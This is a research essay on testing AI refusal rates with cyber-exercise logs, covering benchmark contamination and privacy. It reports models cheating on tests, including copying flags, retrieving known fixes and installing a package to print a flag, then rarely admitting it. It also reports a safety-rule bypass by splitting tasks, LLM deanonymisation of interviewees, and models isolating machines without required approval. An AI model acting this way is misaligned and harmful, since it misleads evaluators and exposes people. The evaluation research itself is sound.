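A serious objection to matched pairs is that defenders choose words like "payload" for the information they give about the task. A web shell, for example, is a script that lets an attacker run commands through a website. "Script" is too broad to replace "web shell", and a model asked to find "a script" on a server would give a vaguer answer. Describing what the script does makes the request longer and possibly more alarming. An evaluator who keeps only terms with easy substitutes will learn least about the technical terms that defenders can't avoid.

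Brunswik's objection to experiments that separate things normally found together also applies here. A neutral version may be clear, yet no defender would type it. Asking practitioners whether they would write the neutral version helps, but discarding every unnatural version may leave few pairs.

Exercise logs offer a partial solution, because several teams often face the same attack. One team may ask about "a payload in /tmp" and another about "a weird file in /tmp". Both wordings are natural, and the organisers' records can confirm that the file was the same. These pairs are less tightly controlled than edited ones, since one team may be more skilled or may already know more about the attack. They would still be a useful check on the edited pairs, because similar results from both kinds would make artificial wording less of a worry.

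On a public service, a word like "payload" can also be weak evidence of the user's intent. If a model responds differently to the two versions, the word changed its behaviour, but that change was not necessarily a mistake. Linder and colleagues judge requests by their technical content, so under their approach both versions should get the same response. Someone who wants models to weigh intent could accept a small difference if a malicious user could do harm with the answer. For the request about who owns a file, a difference is hard to defend on either view, because the answer is harmless whoever asks.

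Even if sensitive words make a refusal much more likely, they change the overall refusal rate very little where they are rare, as they were in the competition's log. A security team that analyses malware all day would use them far more often, so the same effect would cause more of its requests to be refused.

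## Contamination and what the tested model has already seen

An evaluator who replays last year's log on a new model can't assume that the model hasn't seen the requests before. Contamination is a tested model's exposure to the test material, or to answers to it, before the test. It affects ability tests and refusal tests differently. In an ability test, a model can memorise the right answer to a puzzle. A request in a refusal test has no such answer, but a developer can train a model to stop refusing that particular request.

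An exercise log can become contaminated in five ways. In the table, "too high" means the score is higher than the same model would get on material it had never seen.

| Route | Ability score | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers reuse a scenario with published solutions | Too high | Probably little change |
| The company behind the players' assistant stores their prompts and trains on them | Too high, for that company's models only | Either way, for that company's models only |
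| A released log enters the training data | Too high | Either way, because the log contains both help and refusals |
| Earlier turns contain an older model's answers | Too high after good answers, too low after bad ones | Too high after a refusal, probably too low after help |
| A developer tunes a model against a published refusal set | Little change | Too low on those requests |

### Reused scenarios and published solutions

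After a CTF, players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved each puzzle, so a model tested on an old puzzle may have read the solution in training. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested two AI agent systems, with three models each, on 180 published puzzles from 2017 to 2023 and in five live contests in 2025, where the puzzles were new. The agents solved 14.4% of the published puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. The three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded) ranked in the same order on both.

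The live puzzles may have been harder. Lee and colleagues judged the two sets to be broadly comparable, but they relied on ratings of whole contests and acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. They also told one agent system to ignore anything it already knew about a published puzzle, and its successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But an instruction can't remove what a model has learned, and this one might also have kept the agent from using general knowledge it needed.

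New puzzles don't always produce lower scores. For the contest described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) used older tasks to set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the puzzles. It solved 14 of the 20 new ones, and four of the seven AI agents in the contest solved 19. A difference in difficulty between old and new puzzles can therefore hide the effect of contamination or be mistaken for it.

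Software engineering provides more direct evidence of memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 500 tasks based on real bugs that programmers had already fixed. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to elicit anything they had memorised. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose hidden tests required a setting that the task description never mentioned. Its written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the software's release notes.

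OpenAI showed that the models had seen some of the answers, but didn't estimate how much this raised their scores. An incident drill has the same weakness if it uses the same scenario every year and the organisers publish a sample solution on their website. Contamination probably affects refusals less, because a write-up explains how to solve a puzzle, not whether a model should help. A model might still be more likely to help with a famous puzzle it recognises, because its training data included the fact that the target is fictional.

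### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can also look up the answer while taking the test. Lee and colleagues gave one of their agent systems a search tool, and its success rate on the published puzzles rose from 12.59% (68 of 540) to 24.07% (130 of 540), a gain of 62 successes. The logs contained 63 cases of an agent copying a flag from an outside source and another eight of an agent following a write-up. In one case, the agent installed a software package made for the test set and used it to print the flag.

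Copying appears to have been much rarer in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs from Cybench, a set of 40 published CTF tasks, a model succeeded by using a flag or walkthrough from the internet. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, attributes three of these cases to GPT-5 and one to o3. The setup probably explains much of the difference, because Lee and colleagues' agent began every puzzle with a web search.

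Newer models have looked up answers on coding tests far more often than older ones. After finding contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later reported that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding company Cursor, Jain found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on this set came from retrieving the known fix. Cursor then removed the record of later code changes and blocked access to most of the internet.

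| Model | Ordinary setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The score of an older model, Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point, so comparing the two Claude models in the ordinary setup would have overstated the progress between them.

The share of answers a model looks up can overstate how much its score is inflated. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 400 tasks, but solved only about 100 fewer when the environment was sealed. It could apparently solve most of the other 300 or so by itself, and looked up the fix because that was easier.

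*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in medical exam questions. In one of its six question sets, an AI research agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions while searching the web. Yet the largest score inflation reported for any set was 4 percentage points, partly because the agent could already answer many of the leaked questions.

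Even the 4 points are uncertain. They match the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions in one set (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no search result pointed to test material (20.8%). With so few questions, chance could easily produce that difference. In two other sets, the agent did worse on the questions where search results did point to test material, perhaps because it searched for longer when a question was hard. Comparing leaked and unleaked questions is therefore a poor substitute for running the same questions with and without access to the answers, as Cursor did.

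Evaluators can block the sites most likely to hold the answers. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the code's history and blocking GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, but acknowledges that models may find other ways to get the answers. Blocking sites makes a security exercise less realistic, because defenders search the web all the time. The alternative is to allow web access and check how the model used it. NIST recommends starting with automated reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then having people discard the false alarms.

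Evaluators cannot rely only on asking a model whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked on the institute's hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching for solutions. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

In a refusal test, a model with web access has no flag to copy, but it might find a page that describes the test and change its behaviour. An evaluator who leaves web search on, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did, should at least check whether any search led the model to the published log.

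### Fresh puzzles and checked logs

The surest way to avoid published solutions is to use unpublished puzzles. Tang and colleagues used 17, written for their campus CTF with support from a security firm, and ran their AI agents in parallel with the human contest, so no write-ups existed for the agents to find. This protection is temporary, because the researchers plan to release the puzzles for others to use.

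Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, so evaluators have a steady supply of new puzzles if organisers let AI agents enter. Lee and colleagues built a system that enters several agents through one team account. It submits only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the agents take up a single place on the scoreboard, and it hides each agent's successes from the others. But a live contest ends after a day or two, so they had too little time to repeat the runs and calculate margins of error.

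When organisers reuse puzzles or can't keep the answers secret, they can check how each player reached the flag. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe student contests held from 2023 to 2025 in which teams solved CTF puzzles with help from AI models. Teams could not use public write-ups or outside code, and they had to submit their conversations with the model or their agent's record of its actions. The organisers checked these logs for intermediate steps that led to the flag, such as a command and its output. A correct flag without such steps earned no credit, and the researchers excluded it from their analysis.

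These checks were necessary because the organisers of the main 2025 contest had supplied the correct flags with the puzzles so that teams could verify their answers. A log check should catch a team that copied a flag from those files. It is less likely to catch a model that remembers a write-up, because the model can run the same commands as the original solver and leave a convincing record. Log checks therefore work best on new puzzles.

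### Stored prompts, released logs and tuned refusals

Players who use a commercial assistant send every request to the company that runs it. Depending on the account and its settings, the company may be able to train later models on those requests, which would make comparisons with other companies' models unfair. The players in the campus CTF used Claude models, for example, so any such training would affect later versions of Claude but not GPT or Gemini.

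If the company trains on the old replies unchanged, the new model may learn to repeat the refusals in them. If it corrects the replies first, the new model may refuse less, perhaps only on requests very similar to those in the log. Organisers can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on their own machines, or by getting the company to agree not to keep the prompts.

Evaluators need a similar agreement for the test itself, because replaying a private log through a company's service shows the company every request. The set becomes less private with each additional company whose models they test this way.

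Publishing the log exposes it to every developer. Publishers can add a unique string of characters, often called a canary, so that developers can find the file in their training data and remove it. Evaluators can also test for exposure by asking a model to complete the string. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for such strings and that publishers take more care, for example by protecting files with a password. Neither canaries nor passwords help once somebody quotes a request in a blog post without the canary. Restricting access works better and also protects the players' privacy.

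Developers can also train on a published refusal set deliberately. Campbell and colleagues recommend training models on past over-refusals. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 2,390 requests from the student competition until it refuses almost none of them. Students who ask the same questions next year would benefit, but the new refusal rate on those requests would no longer show how often the model refuses other defenders. The model might have learned to help with default-password tools and still refuse to explain a piece of ransomware that no team asked about.

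A developer can tune a model against a public set without training on it or intending to cheat. This happens when a team tries several versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest refusal rate on that set. Evaluators therefore need held-back sets, which are requests collected in the same way as the published ones but kept private. OpenAI likewise recommends tests that experts write privately, though it notes that they take a lot of resources.

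### An older model's answers in the conversation

Replaying a request with its earlier turns gives the new model some of the old model's work. In the campus CTF, players almost never rejected a command the assistant suggested, and they typically approved its next step within 14 seconds. The puzzle author reviewed some of the logs and thought that many players were just passing text between the assistant and the computer. So by the tenth message, the player may be pasting in the output of a command that the old model chose.

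If the old model found the flaw in a program before the point where the new model takes over, the new one starts with most of the puzzle solved, and its score will be too high. If the old model misunderstood the puzzle, the new one starts with a wrong theory and a page of irrelevant output, which could make a strong model look weak. The puzzles' author saw beginners spend a long time on such false leads after giving the assistant too little information.

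Earlier replies can also make a refusal more or less likely. An evaluator can measure this by replaying each request twice, once with the full history and once with only the player's own messages. If the refusal rate is 6% with the old replies and 10% without them, the replies lower it by about four percentage points. Removing the replies won't work for requests that refer to the assistant's suggestions. The evaluator could instead score only the first message of each conversation, which no assistant has influenced, but this excludes most of what players ask in a long incident.

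### When a model wrote the request

Players' use of AI also changes what later logs contain. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' contest whose organisers had seen no need for an AI policy because they thought language models were not much help. In an experiment afterwards, the researchers had an agent download every puzzle and start a separate AI solver for each one. This setup solved 20 puzzles in under ten minutes. Software would have produced nearly all the requests in a log of such a session.

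Contests can reward the use of autonomous agents. In the main 2025 contest that Xi and colleagues studied, the 17 teams that worked by talking to a model solved an average of 2.7 puzzles. The two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. The last two groups were so small that differences in the teams' skill may explain much of the gap, but the organisers also gave bonus credit for autonomous approaches.

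Even a log of human players may contain requests that a model wrote. A player might ask one chatbot to write a prompt for another, then paste in the result, and the log would record this synthetic prompt as the player's own. It may be longer and tidier, with a more careful explanation of its purpose, than what the player would have typed. Any of these differences could change whether a model refuses.

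Model-written text is hard to detect. The organisers of RitzSec, an online contest, banned about 100 teams for breaking its limits on AI use. They looked for invented flags of a kind that people almost never submit, required write-ups from teams eligible for prizes, and interviewed the top teams about the hardest puzzles. They treated unusually fast solutions only as a reason to look closer. Macaulay and colleagues consider automatic monitoring too weak to rely on, partly because players can retype a model's text.

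Their study can't show how common model-written requests are, because it draws on the researchers' own experience, public discussions and three interviews, and concerns CTFs rather than defence competitions. But evaluators can ask organisers to collect the missing information. Qualifiers for the 2026 DEF CON contest let players describe their own AI use as none, low or human-led. Xi and colleagues required teams that combined human and AI work to document where one handed over to the other. With records like these, an evaluator could calculate separate refusal rates for human-written and model-written requests.

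Older logs avoid this problem but have had more time to end up in training data. In 2021, researchers published shell commands that trainees at Masaryk University had typed. The commands predate ChatGPT, so no chatbot suggested them, but anyone training a model has been able to download them for about five years.

### Comparing a published year with a held-back year

An evaluator with logs from two years of the same competition can use one year to check the other for contamination. Suppose the organisers publish the first year's requests and keep the second year's private. The evaluator then replays both sets on a model released before publication and on a newer one.

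| | Published year | Held-back year |
|---|---|---|
| Older model refuses | 13% | 12% |
| Newer model refuses | 4% | 11% |
| Fall | 9 points | 1 point |

The older model treats the two years almost alike, so they seem about equally likely to provoke refusals. The newer model has improved by nine points on the published requests but by only one on the private ones. The evaluator subtracts one fall from the other:

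difference between the differences = (13 − 4) − (12 − 11) = 8 points

If the developer's general progress would have lowered both rates equally, eight of the nine percentage points are specific to the published requests, most likely because the developer trained on them or tuned against them. A press release could accurately report a fall from 13% to 4% on that set, but the one-point fall in the other rate would be a better guide to what other defenders can expect.

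Another explanation is that the two years contain different kinds of request. Perhaps most refusals in the published year concerned malware analysis, and most in the held-back year concerned password tools. A developer who had never seen either log might have fixed refusals about malware everywhere and left those about password tools alone. That would produce the same table, but the improvement would be real for defenders who analyse malware. The older model's similar totals don't rule this out, because different mixtures of requests can both average about 12%.

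The eight-point difference could also be due to chance. With 1,000 independent requests in each year, its 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But if each log came from ten teams whose results were related as in the earlier example, 1,000 requests would give only as much information as about 168 independent ones. The margin would then be about nine points, and chance could explain the result. This calculation somewhat overstates the margin, because both models answer the same requests.

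The evaluator can test the rival explanation by comparing the two years within each task. If the newer model refuses far fewer of the published malware requests but just as many of the private ones, a general fix for malware can't explain the gap. Organisers can also split a single year's log at random, so that both halves have a similar mix of requests, then publish one half and hold back the other. They should keep near-identical requests in the same half. Otherwise, training on one team's published request would also lower refusals of another team's copy in the private half, making the contamination harder to detect.

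Rewording the published requests is an easier check. If the newer model refuses 4% of the originals but 10% of the reworded versions, it has probably learned the original wording. A rate of 4% on both would make this explanation unlikely, but the developer could still have trained the model on those particular tasks.

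## Privacy, consent and secrets in exercise records

Organisers may have to withhold parts of a log because of what people typed, as well as to prevent contamination. Suppose someone in a company's incident drill asks an assistant: "Dana in payroll clicked the link. Her password is Summer24!, so can I log in to 10.2.0.7 as her and look around?" Publishing this request could harm the participant, Dana and the company. It would show that the participant proposed something the company probably forbids, and that Dana, who may not even be taking part in the drill, fell for the trick. It would also reveal a password and the address of one of the company's machines.

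Removing a participant's name protects only that participant. Participants can likewise consent to the release of their own words, but not on behalf of the company or other people named in the records. Slagell and Yurcik explain in *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* that organisations hesitate to share logs because they fear having their networks "mapped out" by attackers.

Organisers of a live competition can wipe the fictional company's network after the event, so that passwords recorded in the logs no longer work. This doesn't help if they reuse the network the next year, or if a student types a password that also opens a personal account. Incident drills can come closer to real secrets. For example, the drill that Švábenský and colleagues ran at Masaryk University was based on an actual attack on the university.

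### Why competitors are easy to single out

Re-identification means working out who a person is from a record with the names removed. It gets easier as the number of possible people shrinks. The US student final has ten teams of at most eight, so a reader of its log starts with at most 80 candidates, and news stories about the event name some of them. If the reader can tie a request to one team, at most eight remain. A remark like "I'm the only one here who knows Linux" may then identify the person to anyone who knows the team.

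Timestamps make it easier to identify a team. Suppose a public scoreboard shows that one team's web shop went down at 10:14, and someone in the log asks "why did our shop just die?" at 10:15. The reader can tell which team asked. If the log gives each team a code, the reader also knows which team sent every other message under that code.

Masaryk's drill platform timestamps each record to the microsecond, and trainees work in teams of three or four. Švábenský and colleagues state that the platform stores nothing that could identify a trainee and that nobody can link the exported data to individuals. A stranger probably couldn't, but a classmate might, by remembering which team took 30 minutes to visit the compromised website when the average was 15.5 minutes.

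Competition results can also identify a team. Campbell and colleagues set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score. If they had published the two side by side, anyone with the final scores could have identified every team. Removing the team labels altogether would be safer, but nobody could then calculate a proper margin of error without knowing which requests came from the same team. A reasonable compromise is to use random team codes, leave out the scores and give the order of requests instead of the clock time, although this prevents outside researchers from measuring how long a team took to recover after a refusal.

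Macaulay and colleagues used pseudonyms for the people they interviewed about CTFs and also made contextual details vaguer, because the competitive community is so small.

### What a model with web search can find

The best evidence on re-identifying people from this kind of text comes from interviews, not exercises. In December 2025, after removing some identifying details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work.

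Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the scientists in the 125 interviews. One model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, with web search, looked for publications matching each description and rated its confidence in them. Its confidence was "very high" for seven interviews. Li checked those by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. Some of the six publications were dissertations, which have a single author. The others narrowed the interviewee down to a paper's co-authors.

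Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got past the models' safety rules with little difficulty by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless, such as finding a paper on a given subject. The seventh interview seemed to describe a paper still under review, so it may become identifiable once the paper is published, and a released log can become less safe over time in the same way.

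Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, the model reported a candidate with high or very high confidence for 124 of them (9.9%). Only 61 of those candidates were named people. Another 60 were Anthropic's own dataset, which the model had found online, and three were businesses. The researchers reran the 60 dataset cases, and this time 11 of them also pointed to a person.

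They then ran each of the 72 interviews up to four times and counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. Forty-two interviews passed, and a less direct method added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4%). This figure is still uncertain because nobody has confirmed the identities. The procedure tests whether the model's answers are consistent, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer. It would also reject a correct name that the model found in only one of four runs.

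Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so that the correct identities were known. The five best of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. These people had chosen to be public, so the figure is weak evidence of how identifiable the average student is. More worrying for organisers, three downloadable models named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews without searching the web, so blocking web search would not have protected the people they identified.

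The risk also depends on how much of a person's work is online. When the researchers counted only confident answers, models found about half of the professors on average but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with many other people.

No one appears to have published such an attack on an exercise log. Most single requests probably reveal less about a person than a long interview does, and "how do I list scheduled tasks?" reveals almost nothing. But an attacker with a list of 80 finalists has a far easier search than one who must search the whole web. If the log links all of one person's requests, small hints can also add up over two days.

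### What anonymisation costs

The usual way to anonymise text is to run a program that masks names, places, dates and similar items. Wen and Li tried this on 143 of their artificial interviews that at least one model had solved. Afterwards, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of them. The program changed only 0.42% of the characters, and the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time.

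Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether language models could do better. They used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an attack had traced to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. They anonymised the interviews in several ways, then had three models with web search try to identify the people again. They also measured how much useful content was left, using 4,758 pairs that each linked a fact about the interviewee to something the interviewee had said.

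| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and dates | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can't guess personal traits | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
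| Word-by-word random substitution, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA first has a model with web search list the details that could identify this particular person. It then marks the passages containing those details, rewrites only those passages in several ways, and keeps the version that reveals the least. The detailed instructions probably did worse than the brief ones because they also specified what to preserve.

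AURA gives the best balance in the table, but it loses about a quarter of the content and offers no guarantee. Even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Li and colleagues also measured only whether the facts survived, while a refusal test depends on the wording too. If a rewrite turned "dump the creds" into "export the login details", the facts would survive, but the request would be partly synthetic and might get a different response. An evaluator who uses such a tool should at least check that it leaves sensitive terms and authorization signals unchanged.

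### Giving each machine one false name

Security logs need different treatment because their meaning depends on which machine did what to which other machine. The invented example below is shown first with half of its names deleted at random, then with consistent replacement, in which a given host, user or address always gets the same false name.

| Original | Random deletion | Consistent replacement |
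|---|---|---|
| 10:02 jmiller logs in to web01 from 203.0.113.8 | 10:02 jmiller logs in to [removed] from [removed] | 10:02 user-A logs in to web-1 from outside-X |
| 10:05 jmiller connects from web01 to db02 | 10:05 [removed] connects from web01 to db02 | 10:05 user-A connects from web-1 to database-1 |
| 10:07 db02 sends 4 GB to 203.0.113.8 | 10:07 [removed] sends 4 GB to 203.0.113.8 | 10:07 database-1 sends 4 GB to outside-X |

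The original shows a probable theft. Somebody logged in from an outside address, moved from the web server to the database, and sent 4 GB back to the same address. In the middle column, neither a defender nor a model can tell whether these three events are connected, and the deletion hasn't protected the user, because jmiller's name is still there. The right-hand column hides every name but still shows what happened and how the events are connected. It also keeps each machine's role, which matters because web servers normally contact databases.

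Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts*, used consistent replacement on real logs from the security team of a financial organisation. A private dictionary that never leaves the organisation determined the false names. They produced eight datasets with 16,009 records and built 37 training challenges from them. Trainees can solve these only if they recognise the same machine or account in different logs. The researchers haven't yet reported how many trainees succeed, so the challenges show only that the data can support an investigation in principle.

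The researchers then assessed the datasets and decided they were not safe to publish. Of the distinct names and other values identifying users, machines and similar entities, 56.86% occurred only once, and a rare value can identify a person or a system. An automatic scan also found three strings that looked like email addresses, 191 file paths of a kind that can contain a username, and 10,177 appearances of public internet addresses. Barbieri and colleagues describe these as reasons for a closer look, not confirmed leaks. They acknowledge that the logs' consistency makes them useful but also easier to link to real people and machines.

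Slagell and Yurcik explain how an outsider can exploit that consistency. If an organisation has one public web server and a single false address receives 95% of the web traffic, the outsider knows that the address belongs to that server. An outsider can also scan the network in a recognisable pattern, for instance on ports 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13, and later look for that pattern in the published log. Once they have worked out which machine a false name stands for, they can identify that machine wherever the name appears.

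The red team in a competition could undo many of the false names from memory, without planting anything, because its members know which machine they attacked at which minute. Organisers can limit the damage by using new false names for each release, as Barbieri and colleagues plan to do, and perhaps for each team. But if the names differ between teams, researchers can't tell when two teams are asking about the same machine, and they need to know that to compare natural wordings of one problem.

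### Whether masking changes the response

A masked request may be safe to share but still be a poor test if models respond to it differently from the original. No published study appears to have compared refusals of original and masked requests from an exercise. The nearest evidence is an uncontrolled experiment by Campbell and colleagues, in which refusals became less common after a model rewrote requests to remove wording such as "NCCDC" and "blue team". A privacy tool would also remove "NCCDC", because it names an organisation, so an evaluator who masked the log before testing might report too low a refusal rate.

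Masks can also make a request impossible to answer. For example, "Is Summer24! strong enough?" can't be answered once the password is replaced with [PASSWORD]. Using another password with the same pattern, such as "Winter31!", keeps the question answerable. But invented details have to be consistent. When Wen and Li replaced true details with false ones, several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. A model that detects such contradictions in a replayed log might also infer that the log may be a test.

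Barbieri and colleagues gave two commercial models 200 anonymised security incidents and asked for response plans. Depending on the model and the instructions, between 36% and 87% of the plans broke the organisation's rules, typically by isolating or restoring a machine without the required approval. The analysts who originally handled the incidents broke no rules, but they had seen the full records, and the researchers acknowledge that anonymisation may have removed context. Some of the gap could therefore come from the anonymisation, but the researchers can't tell how much because they didn't test the models on the original records.

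The holder of a log can test whether masking changes how often a model refuses by running the original and masked versions of each request several times on its own machines. It can then publish only the two refusal rates. If they are close, outsiders can use the masked set with more confidence.

### How organisers have asked for consent

The campus CTF that Tang and colleagues studied is a good model for handling consent and privacy. An ethics board approved the study, and each participant went through a five-minute consent process before the contest and received $10 for completing the study. Only 41 of the 95 players joined the study, so people could evidently compete without being studied. The researchers avoided collecting sensitive identifiers, kept the raw logs within the team and released anonymised ones. Letting players opt out can make the logs less representative, since the players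 who agree may differ from those who don't.

Practice at Masaryk University has varied by exercise. For the incident drill, Švábenský and colleagues told trainees that researchers might use their anonymised data, and the university didn't require ethics approval. For the hands-on exercises there and at two US colleges, Švábenský and colleagues gave participants a written explanation and obtained their informed consent before the exercises began. The researchers also manually checked the data for personal information before publishing it. The universities' ethics boards waived review. Notice alone is weaker than consent, particularly when students earn course points for taking part, as they did in the drill.

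WildChat gives users free chatbot access in return for recording their conversations. These terms are clear, but they cover only the users, not the people those users write about.

The paper by Campbell and colleagues doesn't describe any consent, ethics review or anonymisation. The students may have agreed to the research in the competition's paperwork, and a paper can leave such things out. But the paper prints one request in full, and readers can't tell whether its writer agreed to that. Anyone who wants to reuse the 2,390 conversations should ask about consent first.

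The consent people give can also be inadequate. When Li reported the attack on the interviews, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts. It had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous, and it called its own redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its AI interviewer had assured people in the largest group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down at least temporarily and seek consent again. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had only clarified the dataset's description.

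A participant who heard the interviewer's assurance could reasonably have expected anonymity, even though Anthropic is right that agreement to publish raw transcripts is broad. Li points out that some interviewees doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employers might not allow. Students under attack in an exercise could easily do all three. An honest consent form would tell them that an AI model may be able to identify them even after the organisers remove their names.

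### What the law adds

An organiser still has legal duties after an ethics board approves a project or waives review. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about a person whom someone could reasonably identify. That normally includes a log with false names if the organiser keeps a list linking them to the real ones. The organiser needs a legal basis for using the data, must tell people what it will do with them, and should keep no more than it needs. Consent is one possible basis, but a weak one for employees, who may not feel free to refuse their employer. The regulation makes it easier to reuse data for research, provided the researchers protect the people concerned.

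In the United States, a federal law called FERPA generally bars universities that receive federal education money from disclosing identifiable student records without written consent. It has exceptions, including one for certain studies. Its coverage of a competition's chat log may depend on whether a university or an outside organiser keeps the log. Employment contracts and confidentiality agreements with customers may matter as much as privacy law for company drills.

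### Three ways to share a log

A holder can publish the log, give it to approved researchers, or keep it and run other people's tests on its own premises.

| | Privacy | Outside checking | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Weakest, because nobody can call back a copy | Anyone can repeat the test | Developers can train on it |
| Controlled access | Depends on every approved user | Approved researchers can repeat the test | One careless user is enough |
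| Tests on the holder's premises | Strongest | Outsiders mostly have to trust the holder | Very low for models that run locally |

Public release is the best choice for science when the content is harmless, as commands typed on a training network mostly are. Public release is hard to justify for conversations from a national final, because few people could have written them and re-identification is improving quickly.

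Controlled access suits researchers who need to read the requests, for example to decide whether a refusal was an error. Slagell and Yurcik propose several standard levels of anonymisation, so that an organisation can choose a level based on how much it trusts the recipient. A university partner might get full sentences with false names, and a stranger only the task and the outcome. Barbieri and colleagues similarly keep raw records inside the organisation, use anonymised datasets as a middle tier, and would give outside reviewers a vetted subset with programs that check the counts.

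Running tests on the holder's premises protects people best, but it works fully only with models the holder can download, since a commercial model's developer usually receives the requests. Web search can also expose private details, because the model may include them in its queries. Wen and Li describe a model that was told not to identify anyone but used the subject's real name in two of its eight searches. They chose not to release their own artificial interviews and are designing a service to run tests for other researchers. Such a service also has to stop models from repeating private details in their replies.

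The main weakness of this arrangement is that outsiders can't see mistakes. A holder can reduce this weakness by publishing the scoring program and, for each group, the number of requests and refusals and the results of hand-checking. Readers could then catch most of the problems in the competition study's figures without seeing the requests. The holder would need to merge very small groups, since a count for a team of three can reveal who asked what. The holder could also let an independent researcher inspect the log on site, and publish a few dozen requests whose authors have read them and agreed to their release.
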